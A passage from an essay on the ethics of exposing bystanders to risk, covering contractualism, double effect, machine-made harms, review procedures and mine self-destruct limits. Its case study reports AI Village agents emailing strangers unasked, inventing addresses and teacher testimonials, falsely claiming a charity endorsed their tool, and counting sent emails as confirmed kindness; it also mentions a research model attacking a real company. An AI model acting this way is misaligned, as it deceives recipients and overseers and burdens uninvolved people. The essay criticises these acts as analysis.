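The rule explains well why ordinary driving is acceptable, since drivers expose one another to roughly equal risks. It gives much less support to a company running ten thousand agents, which exposes each bystander to far more risk than any bystander could impose in return. The volunteers who maintain Wikipedia may well use the models that crawlers helped to train, so the exchange might benefit them, but that wouldn't show that their share of the benefit is fair.

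Whether a risk is acceptable also depends heavily on how large a "system" one considers. Almost any risk can be justified if the system is modern society as a whole, because nearly everyone is better off in it than in the wild, but almost none can if the system is one crawler and one small archive. Hansson doesn't specify the size, and an operator would be tempted to choose the one that makes its own risks look most acceptable.

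### One expected death among a million people

Suppose a company wants to run autonomous delivery drones for ten years. Half a million customers would each save an hour a week. Another million people live under the flight paths and will never use the service, and each of them has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being killed by a falling drone. This case adapts an example about aeroplane debris from *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025).

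Expected deaths = 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

Chance of no deaths = (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

Chance of at least one death ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

With an average of one death, there is about a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that exactly one person dies, and a 26% chance that two or more people die.

Among philosophers, contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, have argued most about when bystanders may be put at risk. In their view, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so sparing a million people a headache cannot justify one person's death, even if the headaches would add up to more total harm. This view leaves open whether a person's objection should be to the risk or to the harm.

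*Ex ante* contractualists judge a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. For a resident with 40 years left to live, a one-in-a-million chance of being killed amounts to an expected loss of about 21 minutes of life. A customer would lose about 520 hours if the authorities banned the drone service. Because the ban would impose the largest burden on any individual, these contractualists would let the drones fly.

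*Ex post* contractualists consider the complaint that the worst-off person in the expected outcome could make. That person, whoever it turns out to be, loses 40 years of life for other people's convenience. No customer would have as strong a complaint if the drones were banned, so on this view it is wrong to fly them.

Two variations show where the approaches separate. In each, the service is certain to kill exactly one resident.

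| Who is at risk | Judging by total welfare | Judging by prospects beforehand | Judging by the victim's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million people, at one in a million each | Permit | Permit | Forbid, if a 63% chance of a death is enough |
| One person, whose name is known | Permit | Forbid | Forbid |
| One person, whom nobody can identify | Permit | Permit | Forbid |

The best-known defence of the ex ante verdict comes from Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018) recounts the example in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health scores 10, life with the paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to any one child and the risky one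 9.99, so anyone who cared only about that child would choose the risky one. About a thousand children would then die, but the doctors could tell each family that they did what was best for that child on the evidence they had.

Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but rejects its conclusion. The argument does not help the drone company, though, because a resident under the flight path gets nothing in return for the risk, and anyone who cared only about that resident would keep the drones away. Endörfer makes this restriction explicit. When one group takes all the benefits and another bears all the risk, nobody can break the choice down into gambles that each person would accept. Most bystanders to untargeted actions are in the residents' position. An ex ante defence of the drones has to rest instead on the claim that 21 minutes is a small thing to ask.

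Rüger's main objection to ex ante contractualism is that its verdict can change solely because you don't know who will die. A villain puts 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he fires. If he fires at the one box made of ordinary glass, the person inside will die. If he fires at the other 25, their thicker glass will save the occupants but leave them disfigured, at 9.5 on the scale of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the weak box, so each has an expected score of about 9.62 if the villain fires at that box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. Ex ante contractualism then favours killing whoever is in the weak box.

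This result would be alarming for oversight, because an operator could make a risk easier to justify by not finding out who would suffer. Frick's view partly guards against this. According to Rüger, Frick excuses ignorance only when finding out more would take more resources than one can justifiably be expected to use. An operator could not plead ignorance if one web search would have shown that its fictional company shared a name with a real one. But the safeguard doesn't help when finding out would take extensive resources or is impossible, as is often the case with untargeted actions.

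The ex post view has the opposite weakness. Taken strictly, it would again rule out everything done on a large scale. Aviation, medicine and road transport all foreseeably kill somebody, and the dead person's complaint outweighs any individual traveller's inconvenience. Endörfer tries to limit this problem by applying the view only to foreseeable harms. He suggests that a harm is foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a probability of roughly 1/*n*, which he restates as a probability close to 1 that there will be at least one victim.

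Those two descriptions don't match. If each person's risk is *k*/*n*, the chance of at least one victim is about 1 − e^(−*k*). For *k* = 1 this is the drone company's 63%, which is far from certain, and reaching 95% takes *k* = 3. In Endörfer's own aeroplane case, ten million people each face a one-in-a-million risk, so *k* is 10 and the chance of at least one victim exceeds 99.99%, which supports his verdict. The drone company meets one of his definitions but not the other, and splitting its service into ten regional companies with a hundred thousand residents each would put each company further below the threshold. Any rule of this kind, like Hansson's, needs to specify which people to count together.

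Compensation narrows the disagreement. Endörfer asks what is owed to Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling debris. On the ex ante view, he argues, Jeb can complain only about having faced a one-in-a-million risk, so his complaint supports only a proportionally smaller payment. Suppose fair compensation for an arm is a million dollars. The airline could pay each of the ten million people at risk one dollar in advance, or pay a million dollars to each of the ten expected victims. Both schemes cost ten million dollars, but the first gives Jeb only one dollar for his arm. Endörfer calls the ex ante view callous for this reason, and thinks that ex post contractualism, which can demand full payment to actual victims, is less prohibitive than its critics suppose. Rahul Kumar, an ex ante contractualist whom he quotes, does want due care and a claim to compensation for anyone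 who is hurt, but Endörfer argues that Kumar's theory cannot explain why.

Full compensation is possible only when the victim can be identified and money can make good the loss. Hansson describes a chemical that raises leukaemia cases among a thousand exposed people from about ten to about fifteen. About five people are ill because of the exposure, but nobody can tell which five. Someone whose home address leaks after an indiscriminate scrape may be in the same position. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that when losses can be repaired but not compensated, it is wrong to risk more of them than anyone could realistically repair. By this standard, a firm able to restore a few deleted accounts by hand should not run an agent where it could delete fifty thousand.

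For the drones, I expect few people would be satisfied by either verdict alone. If the company has already made the drones as safe as it reasonably can, the prospects beforehand make a decent case for flying, but they hardly justify leaving the victim's family with nothing. A company that could not afford to pay the family would be imposing a different and worse risk.

### Whether having no target excuses or aggravates

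The drone company does not want to harm anyone, and many people would say that this counts in its favour. The *doctrine of double effect*, which Catholic moral theologians developed, makes this idea precise. Under the doctrine, a harmful act may be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends the harm neither as an end nor as a means, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. In the standard example, a tactical bomber destroys a weapons factory, foreseeing that some civilians nearby will die, while a terror bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy. Even if both kill the same number of people, the terror bomber acts wrongly under the doctrine, while the tactical bomber's act may be permissible.

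One argument for distinguishing intended harm from foreseen harm is that someone who intends harm will pursue it. If the civilians move, a terror bomber, who aims to kill them, has to follow, whereas a tactical bomber, who aims at a military target, would be glad to see them leave. By this test, an untargeted action looks comparatively innocent. The test is harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent can pursue people its operator never had in mind. Anthropic's research model attacked a company after losing its practice machine, though nobody at Anthropic had intended to harm that company.

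The doctrine also concerns harm that somebody has foreseen and weighed, but with untargeted actions, often nobody has checked who might be harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares throwing a brick at a person from a high building with throwing one down without checking whether anyone is below, and observes that a calculation of probabilities does not obviously capture the moral difference. The careless thrower is better than a murderer because he has no victim in mind, but he has also given no thought to anybody in the street. On one view, that indifference is itself a wrong, even if nobody is below.

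Defenders of double effect can accept much of this, since their doctrine still requires a sufficient reason for the harm, and a person who never considered the harm can hardly have weighed it. The remaining disagreement is over whether indifference can be as bad as malice. Releasing a self-copying program for amusement, knowing that it may shut down hospitals, seems nearly as bad as intending the harm. This is not true of releasing it in the mistaken belief that the network is closed, although failing to check may still be negligent.

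An operator who has no target cannot be blamed for aiming at someone, but is more likely to be blamed for failing to check who could be affected. How much the lack of a target excuses the operator depends on what they did to find out who was at risk, and on whether their findings could have changed the plan.

### Proportionality without a common measure

An operator who has checked carefully for risks and means no harm may still expose bystanders to too much risk for too little benefit. Proportionality forbids this, and in its moral form it is stricter than requiring the benefits to exceed the harms. It applies after the operator has ruled out less harmful ways of achieving the same thing, and it allows a bystander's injury to count for more than an equal gain to a customer.

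Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I classes as indiscriminate an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged by what the attacker could foresee, so a lucky outcome does not excuse a reckless attack. The words "concrete and direct" exclude remote or speculative gains. Civilian operators could usefully adopt the same restriction, because almost any risk will look proportionate when weighed against a benefit as large and vague as technological progress.

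A long-standing objection is that the two sides of the comparison share no unit. Nobody can say how many civilians equal one bridge, or how many leaked medical records equal a faster software test. Converting both sides to money would supply a unit, but it would again let ten-minute savings add up to outweigh four deaths.

Many decisions don't need a unit for weighing harm against good, though the objection is sound for those that do. If two plans achieve the same good, a reviewer can compare their harms alone, as in the middle steps of the American procedure for estimating collateral damage. Some cases are also clear without measurement. Deleting a stranger's account to complete a practice exercise is disproportionate because the exercise would have been just as useful on a closed network.

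That leaves a middle range in which informed people will disagree and no calculation can settle the question, so it matters who decides. In companies and armies alike, the person deciding is usually also the person who wants the benefit. Because risk and benefit have no common unit, that person can easily deceive themselves when comparing them.

### When a machine makes the choice

So far, the operator has imposed the risk. With an autonomous system, the operator starts the action, but the machine may determine who is harmed. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) asks whether this changes what may be done to people. Her examples are self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, but she begins with a general puzzle. A person's right not to be harmed normally corresponds to someone else's duty not to harm them. A machine has no duties, so if it injures someone, it is unclear whose breach of duty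 violated that person's rights.

Eggert considers three answers and finds each inadequate. The first treats the injury as bad luck, like a lightning strike, but this gives too little weight to the victim's rights. The second follows Thomson in holding that rights can be violated without a moral agent. Thomson's critics objected that a falling boulder is under no moral constraint and so cannot violate a right, and Eggert doubts that machines avoid this objection. The third is to program the machine to behave as if it had duties. Eggert objects that it would still lack *moral receptiveness*, the ability to perceive moral considerations, reason about them and care about getting the decision right.

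She concludes that people have a reason, though not always a decisive one, to keep such decisions away from machines. She grants that this reason carries no weight for sorting recycling, and thinks it matters most when someone's rights are at stake.

Delegation to robots might also appear to permit acts that are forbidden to humans, which Eggert calls *perverting permissibility*. Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley seems wrong partly because of what it shows about the person who pushes, and that part of the wrong may be missing if a robot pushes him. To avoid this problem, she suggests focusing on the victim, whose right not to be pushed is the same whoever does the pushing.

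In other respects she thinks the rules for machines should be tighter. A frightened soldier with poor information may have an excuse for shooting the wrong person, and a driver may give some priority to her own safety. Neither reason applies to a machine, because it has no fear and no life to protect. The same reasoning applies to an agent that mistakes a real website for a practice one. A tired employee who made that mistake might deserve some leniency, but an operator cannot claim it on the agent's behalf.

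Double effect is also hard to apply to opaque systems. If an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills civilians, observers may be unable to tell whether the deaths were a side effect or part of how it pursued its goal, so they can't use double effect to judge the attack. Language models at least leave written reasoning to examine, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it attacked a real company, but that reasoning is inconclusive evidence of why the model acted as it did.

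An obvious reply to Eggert is that the duties belong to the people who build and start the machine, just as they would belong to someone who released a tiger in a park and not to the tiger. Tom Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom she discusses, also trace responsibility to people. An operator was reckless if they knew of the danger and negligent if they should have known. Eggert answers that a system can act more independently than this reply assumes, and that some harms may not trace back to any human breach of duty.

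The ethics of risk applies to many of those remaining cases. If an operator took every reasonable precaution and the system still injured somebody, the operator knowingly imposed a risk, just as the drone company does when it flies safely and a drone falls anyway. The operator needs to justify that risk whether or not it could have predicted the machine's particular choice. There may be nobody to punish, but Eggert herself observes that people can owe compensation without being morally to blame, for instance because they caused the harm.

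The hardest case for her argument is a machine that does less harm than people would. She sees real value in having someone who can answer for a wrong, but says that preferring more harm just so that somebody can answer for it would be "fetishistic". Fewer road deaths would be a strong reason to let machines drive. But some of the people the machines killed would have survived if humans had been driving, and the lower total would not invalidate their claims.

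## What a review of appropriateness should ask

In a *review of appropriateness*, someone with the power to refuse an action judges whether it should go ahead, given everyone it may affect. A theory of acceptable risk does not tell the reviewer what to ask about a particular plan, and there is no settled procedure for reviewing the actions of AI agents. But reviewers in medicine, computer research, war and European administration already give some thought to outsiders, and an operator can borrow from them.

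### Four existing reviews

In the United States, most research on human subjects needs advance approval from an institutional review board, a committee at the hospital or university. *The Menlo Report* (2012), by David Dittrich, Erin Kenneally and colleagues, gives ethical guidance for computer research and was funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. In the law of war, Additional Protocol I requires two reviews. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, and Article 57 sets out precautions for each attack. In the EU, Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system.

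| Review | Who reviews | What they ask | Whether bystanders have a say | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research ethics | A board at the research institution | Whether the study minimises risks to participants and justifies those that remain | The rules do not require it | The study cannot start |
| Menlo Report | The researchers, then an ethics board | Who the research affects, the likely harms and benefits, and the worst case | By consent if practicable, otherwise sometimes by notice afterwards | A board can withhold approval or halt the work, but the report proposes no enforcement of its own |
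| Articles 36 and 57 | The state for a new weapon, and those who plan or decide on an attack for each use | Whether the weapon is lawful, and whether the attackers have verified the target and limited civilian harm | No, but attackers must warn civilians if circumstances permit | The attackers must refrain, or cancel or suspend an attack already under way |
| Article 27 | The organisation that will use the AI system | Whom the system may affect, how it may harm them, and what the organisation will do about it | Optional | The article gives nobody a power to refuse |

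The law of war requires a review of each weapon and a separate review of each attack, and AI operators would do well to review both their tools and each use of them. A weapon that has passed its Article 36 review can still be fired at the wrong place, so Article 57 applies to every attack. Similarly, an operator who has checked that an agent's email tool works safely has not yet assessed a task that will lead the agent to write to two hundred strangers.

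Article 27 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a written list of bystanders. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, it applies to public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, the categories of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks to those people. They must also describe the human oversight and what they will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain.

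The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it that July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. The duty will now apply to this class of system from 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* and a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

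Even then, Article 27 will not cover many untargeted actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common kinds of agent by the rules they trigger. It classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk. For an agent that drafts messages to potential customers, it lists transparency, privacy and platform rules but no high-risk category. The number of strangers the agent writes to does not affect the classification.

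### Who has to think about bystanders

Research ethicists have debated risks to outsiders longer than people in other fields have. A person who receives an experimental live vaccine may infect others at home, and a university that tests recycled wastewater in a dormitory exposes visitors as well as the residents who signed up. Jonathan Kimmelman documented many such risks in a 2005 paper on bystanders.

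*Third-Party Risks in Research* (Hausman, 2007) describes a board at the University of Wisconsin that had to consider transplanting a monkey's liver into a patient dying of liver failure. The doctors expected the patient's body to reject the liver but hoped it would work until a human one became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease into humans. The board kept to its rules and considered only the patient, but it first obtained an assurance that other parties knew about the wider risk.

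*Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) grew out of an expert panel that considered whether researchers could ethically infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine, when the volunteers might pass the virus on through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes. The panel concluded that the trial did not have enough value at the time to justify it. Seema Shah, who chaired the panel, says in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* that "no one is on the hook" for risks to bystanders.

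Her group proposed that research funding agencies take the lead and look out for studies with "substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves", as well as studies whose risks are contentious and whose social value depends heavily on circumstances. A small panel, drawn from a national list of ethicists, clinicians, scientists and patient representatives, would then publish an opinion on whether the study should proceed and with what precautions.

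Hausman agrees that somebody must protect outsiders, but gives four reasons why the existing boards should not do it. How much risk the public should bear is a question of policy, and boards neither make policy nor coordinate their decisions. Research on plants or nanotechnology can endanger outsiders without coming before a board, because it has no human subjects. Concern for outsiders may compete with the protection of participants. And a board that spends its time on risks people have accepted is likely to apply the same standard to outsiders, who have not accepted any risk.

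The US health department's advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP, came to the opposite conclusion. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) notes that many boards already consider outsiders, and recommends that boards take responsibility for people who may not know about a risk and cannot protect themselves. It suggests judging such risks by their probability, magnitude and foreseeability, and by how directly the research causes them. However, *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026) still finds no specific limit in US standards on the risk that a study may impose on nonparticipants.

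For companies that run AI agents, SACHRP's practical point seems stronger than Hausman's argument. Hausman can assign bystanders to some better body, but if an operator waits for such a body, nobody will protect them. His second and fourth reasons are still useful warnings. An agent trial looks like a software test, so people may never think of sending it for ethical review. The agent's users, unlike strangers, have accepted its terms and can stop using it, so a reviewer who treats strangers as additional users will protect them too little.

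SACHRP would have boards review only risks greater than those of daily life. This saves a lot of work but suits untargeted actions poorly. Unwanted email is an ordinary nuisance of having an address, so every sender can claim to add nothing unusual, and as the number of senders grows, more unwanted email counts as ordinary. The Menlo Report has a similar weakness, because it recommends judging the risk that a research program accidentally infects other computers in light of the crashes and malicious software that users already encounter.

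### Having a say, and being able to refuse

Hausman regards the missing consent of outsiders as a symptom of a deeper problem. In his view, people at risk should have some voice in regulating the research, and only representative institutions can give them one. None of the four reviews goes that far. The warning that Article 57 requires lets civilians leave but gives them no chance to object. The AI Act's introductory text on Article 27, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, provides that organisations "could involve" representatives of the affected groups, so this is optional.

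The Menlo Report goes into the most detail. It extends respect to people "who are not targets of research yet are impacted", and treats consent as the normal way to show it. But researchers cannot get consent from the owners of hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers. A board may then waive consent under four conditions taken from US research rules: the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate. An internet provider can sometimes consent on its customers' behalf, but one group member's agreement does not bind the others.

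How much the lack of consent matters may depend on whether the action uses people or only affects them. *Bystanders, risks, and consent* argues that researchers may sometimes expose bystanders to significant risk without asking them, and that the permissible risk should rise with the trial's expected benefits. It treats participants differently because a trial risks harming them by using them, whereas any harm to bystanders is a side effect. The distinction is helpful, but an operator cannot assume that everyone outside the project is a bystander in this sense. If an experiment needs strangers to respond, it uses them, and they have the same claim as participants to be asked for consent.

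The consequences of a refusal vary just as much. A US board can stop a study before it starts, or halt it later if something goes badly wrong. The Menlo Report relies on boards to do the same in computer research, but warns that those without technical expertise may wrongly exempt a risky project. Under Article 57, attackers must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, so the power to refuse continues after launch. An organisation that completes an Article 27 assessment only has to notify the authority of the results. Under that article alone, it could record a serious risk and carry on, so the assessment is a useful source of questions but not a review of appropriateness.

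### The questions in order

The ten questions below combine what the four reviews cover. The early ones establish whether the plan makes sense at all, and the later ones set conditions for carrying it out.

1. What is the action for? The operator should name a concrete benefit and the people who will receive it. If nobody can, the reviewer should refuse.

2. Who is within reach? Nannini and colleagues consider an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons to be its provider's most basic task. For an untargeted action, a list of the kinds of people affected is enough. If the operator cannot provide even that, the review should stop until the operator has narrowed the action.

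3. Would these people object if somebody asked them? Often the easiest way to find out is to ask a few. Some objections carry little weight, such as a fraudster's objection to a published warning. But if the action is meant to please or help its recipients and they would rather not receive it, it has failed at its own purpose and the reviewer should refuse.

4. How large is the burden, and what is the worst case? The reviewer needs the total, the share that falls on one person, and an idea of what would happen if many other operators did the same. The Menlo Report also asks researchers to prepare for events that are unlikely but severe. If the worst case is grave and the operator has no means of responding to it, the review should end there.

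5. How far can the operator undo the effects, and who would do the work? A poor answer does not rule an action out, because nobody can fully withdraw a published book either. It does call for stronger answers to the other questions.

6. Is there a less intrusive way? Article 57 requires attackers to choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. If another plan would achieve the same purpose with less burden on outsiders, the reviewer should refuse the present one, even if the burden is small.

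7. Who carries the burden, and who gets the benefit? The Menlo Report warns researchers against selecting a population because it is convenient. Since people can reasonably disagree about fair shares, an uneven answer should lead to a change of plan or a written justification more often than to an outright refusal.

8. What is the most the system may do? The answer should be a number of messages, recipients, requests or hours. Without one, the reviewer has no idea what they are approving and should refuse.

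9. What would make the operator stop, and which person would notice? The operator should choose the signal in advance, for example a first complaint or a run of messages without a welcome. If complaints would reach only the agent, the reviewer should refuse.

10. Who is responsible? This has to be a named person who can stop the system and whom outsiders can contact. If there is nobody, the reviewer should refuse.

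An operator can usually supply a missing limit, stop signal or responsible person in an afternoon, so a refusal on those grounds is a minor setback. Refusals over purpose or likely objections are more serious because the operator may have to abandon the idea. If every answer is tolerable, the reviewer must still use the answers about burden, reversibility and fairness to judge whether the action is proportionate.

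With an AI agent, the reviewer may have to answer these questions before any plan exists, because the operator gives the agent a goal and the agent works out the steps later. The reviewer then has to consider the goal together with the agent's tools and ask, for example, what an agent with an email account might do if told to pursue that goal as hard as it could.

### Random acts of kindness

A widely discussed case from December 2025 shows how the questions would apply. AI Village is a public experiment by Sage, a US non-profit, in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has a computer, a Google account and access to a group chat. By then the experiment had ten agents, built on models from several companies.

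Over two weeks that autumn, four agents built on Claude models had already tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, as the organisers recount in AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025). Only a few dozen reached anybody, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. For one goal, reducing global poverty, an agent had built a tool to check who qualifies for benefits, and the others promoted it. Two staff members at one charity, Heifer International, replied separately, and both turned the tool down.

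One agent told the others that Heifer had "validated" the tool. In later emails, the agents told other charities that Heifer found it valuable, had adopted it, and was deploying it around the world. They also wrote to journalists about a puzzle game and included invented testimonials from teachers. In their post, the organisers treat all this mainly as evidence about whether AI models tell the truth, but it is also evidence that agents with a goal and an email account will write to strangers in bulk.

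On 22 December, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, gave the agents a new goal, which was to perform as many kind acts as they could by the end of the week and make them as wonderful as possible. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's page on the episode, the agents divided up the work within minutes. Much of it was sending thank-you emails to software developers and teachers. On the first day, one agent sent 11 and another sent 24.

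The agents developed a strict procedure for checking that emails had been sent, which was the wrong thing to check. They confirmed that Gmail had displayed its "Message sent" notice and that the email was in the Sent folder. By the fourth day, Christmas Day, the tally was 157 acts. Under Binksmith's rule, the score was closer to one than to 157, because the page mentions one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

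Dan Abramov, a well-known programmer, complained that spamming people was not a kindness and asked the agent to tell the whole village. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, replied "Stop." On 26 December, Binksmith told the agents to send no more unsolicited emails. They had already begun preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead, and 37 minutes later he ruled those out too.

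The page's narrative was written by an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a summary, with a warning that it may contain mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison went through the project's raw logs for *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025), and the main points match them. The agent that emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language, took about six minutes and several sessions to fill in the address, subject and text and press "send". It then recorded four successful checks, all of whether the email had been sent. Pike was furious and said so publicly.

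The summary also conflicts with the logs. In the logs, the email to van Rossum went out at about 18:28 UTC on Christmas Day, but the summary lists his complaint under 18:10, apparently also in UTC. The summary omits Pike and doesn't make clear whether the 157 acts were by one agent or all of them, while the page's introduction refers to hundreds of emails. The timing matters for oversight because, if the first complaint arrived at 18:10, the agent wrote to van Rossum and Pike after somebody had asked it to stop, but the published times are not reliable enough to establish this.

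### What a review would have found

The organisers wanted to see how agents pursue an open-ended goal, and the agents were supposed to do things that people appreciated. Both purposes are legitimate, but Binksmith asked for "a variety of different humans", which could mean anyone with a public email address. A reviewer would have sent the task back and asked for a description of who the agents might contact.

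A reviewer who asked whether these people would object should have decided against sending the thank-you notes. The autumn emails had drawn two rejections and no recorded welcome. The reviewer could also have asked five programmers whether they would like a thank-you note from an AI system. The recipients were not really bystanders to the experiment, because the agents could score only if people responded. *Bystanders, risks, and consent* implies that consent matters most in this situation.

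In time alone, the burden was small. Assume that 157 people each spent one minute opening, reading and deleting an email:

157 × 1 minute = 157 minutes, or about 2.6 hours

If there were 300 emails and each took three minutes, the total would be 15 hours. The three minutes is a guess, and the total leaves out the time that people spent complaining. This estimate supports Binksmith's view, which Willison quotes, that the wasted time was "pretty minimal".

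A review should ask what would happen if many other operators did the same. The agents chose famous people, including Linus Torvalds and Geoffrey Hinton, and other agents are likely to choose them too. If 10,000 operators each had an agent send one thank-you note a year to the same programmer, he would receive about 27 a day. There are already signs of this. Schneier published two unsolicited emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026). The senders described themselves as autonomous agents, though nobody has confirmed that they were. He supposed that models learn from their training data that he is someone to write to about security.

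The reviewer could have looked again at the autumn for a worst case. A charity that believed Heifer had adopted the benefits tool might have used it untested and given poor families wrong advice. A false endorsement is also harder to undo than a thank-you note, because the sender has to find everyone who read it or passed it on.

A less intrusive plan was available. On 26 December, a member of the project's community suggested a website where people could ask the agents for help, and the agents built a working form within hours. If the organisers had started with that, every recipient would have been a volunteer. It would also have been fairer. As it was, the organisers gained the observations, while the burden fell on people whose addresses were easy to find because they had shared their work publicly.

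The agents were told to do as many acts as possible, which encouraged volume instead of limiting it. They had no effective stop signal either, although Binksmith's rule about confirmation could easily have become one. If the agents had been required to pause after 20 emails until five people confirmed that they were pleased, they would almost certainly have stopped there, because only about one in 157 emails was welcomed.

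The emails disclosed that they came from an AI system and gave the project's web address, but the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5". Willison saw several comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment. If the emails had named a person at Sage, the recipients would have had somebody to complain to.

The reviewer did not need to predict anybody's anger, because the missing limit was visible in the task itself and the autumn emails had shown what the agents were likely to do. Binksmith accepted as much when he wrote that the team should probably have changed the instructions during the poverty goal, though all this is easy to see in hindsight, and he said that people's reactions were more negative than his team would have predicted. The review questions would still have allowed a version of the task with, for example, 50 volunteers, a maximum number of messages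 and a person reading the replies.

### Whether realistic tests need strangers

Binksmith argued in defence that the project aims to find out how well agents perform real-world tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and that agents need to interact with the real world to do these tasks. Hawking (2025), in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, quotes him calling such observation "generally valuable and important".

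Willison accepts that the experiment is an interesting test of AI models, but he objects to wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He thinks the organisers' post about the autumn emails misses the point by concentrating on the agents' errors, because even accurate emails would have gone to strangers without human review. In his view, deciding to take up a stranger's time should remain "a uniquely human decision".

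The defence justifies contact with real people only if they have agreed to it. In Binksmith's own examples, shoppers choose to visit a shop and guests choose to attend an event, so an experiment can be realistic and still rely on volunteers.

A better defence is that volunteers know they are dealing with an AI system and may be more patient with it than strangers would be, so some findings may be available only from people who were not expecting the message. The Menlo Report would allow researchers to waive consent for some experiments of this kind, as long as the risk is minimal, no practicable alternative exists and the researchers explain themselves afterwards. The kindness task would probably have failed the second condition, because researchers could have observed the agents' tendency to count sent emails instead of pleased recipients just as well with volunteers.

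The defence can also point out that a public experiment exposed bad behaviour before companies gave similar agents to millions of users, and took up perhaps a few hours of the recipients' time. That is a real benefit, and the published logs made Willison's investigation possible. The argument was stronger in the autumn, when the behaviour was new. By December the organisers already knew that their agents would email strangers, so repeating the experiment without a limit taught them less while taking up just as much of the recipients' time.

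Willison's rule may be too strict if it requires a person to decide on every contact. In a comment on Schneier's post, Damien Charlotin said that agents should sometimes approach third parties, for instance to report wrongdoing or get legal advice. An agent that discovers a leaking database might also help the database's owner by writing at once. The recipients of these messages would have a clear reason to want them, whereas the recipients of the thank-you notes did not.

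## Limiting how far and how long an action can reach

A reviewer who approves an untargeted action cannot examine each of its effects, but can insist on limits before it starts. The operator can restrict whom a system may contact, how often and how fast it may act, and when it must stop. The operator can also release something to a few people first, or run the system in a closed environment. These limits can protect people whom nobody has identified. Governments have long relied on them for mines, one of the oldest autonomous systems. A mine acts on whoever triggers it, and the person who laid it may be far away by then.

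### Mines that stop working

In 1907, governments at a peace conference in The Hague agreed on a convention about automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. The preamble, in the text on the US State Department's history site, says a ban was impossible at the time, so the convention restricts the mines instead. Unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.

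The convention required states that lacked suitable mines to convert their stock only "as soon as possible", and its rules applied only if every country in the war had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the convention's history, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since, though it has influenced the customary law on sea mines. The convention also doesn't cover modern mines that respond to a ship's sound or magnetic field.

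The most exact limits for land mines are in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that regulates particular kinds of weapon. States strengthened its original protocol on mines in 1996. The new version, Amended Protocol II, covers among other things *remotely delivered* anti-personnel mines, which artillery fires or aircraft drop. Under the technical annex, in UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II*, these mines need a mechanism that destroys them, and no more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. They also need a back-up that disables them, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. For 10,000 mines:

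Not self-destructed after 30 days: up to 10,000 × 10% = 1,000

Still working after 120 days: up to 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10

If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can be allowed to fail in at most 1% of the mines that the first mechanism missed, since 10% × 1% = 0.1%. A manufacturing fault that affected both would make this calculation invalid. The figures are requirements for design and construction, so mines left in mud over a winter may fail more often.

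On paper, the limits remove nearly all of the danger. Suppose that one working mine left in the ground for one day counts as one mine-day. Over ten years, 10,000 permanent mines produce 36.5 million mine-days. If the self-destructing mines only just meet the limits, and every failure lasts as long as possible, the total is

(10,000 × 30) + (1,000 × 90) + (10 × 3,530) = 425,300 mine-days

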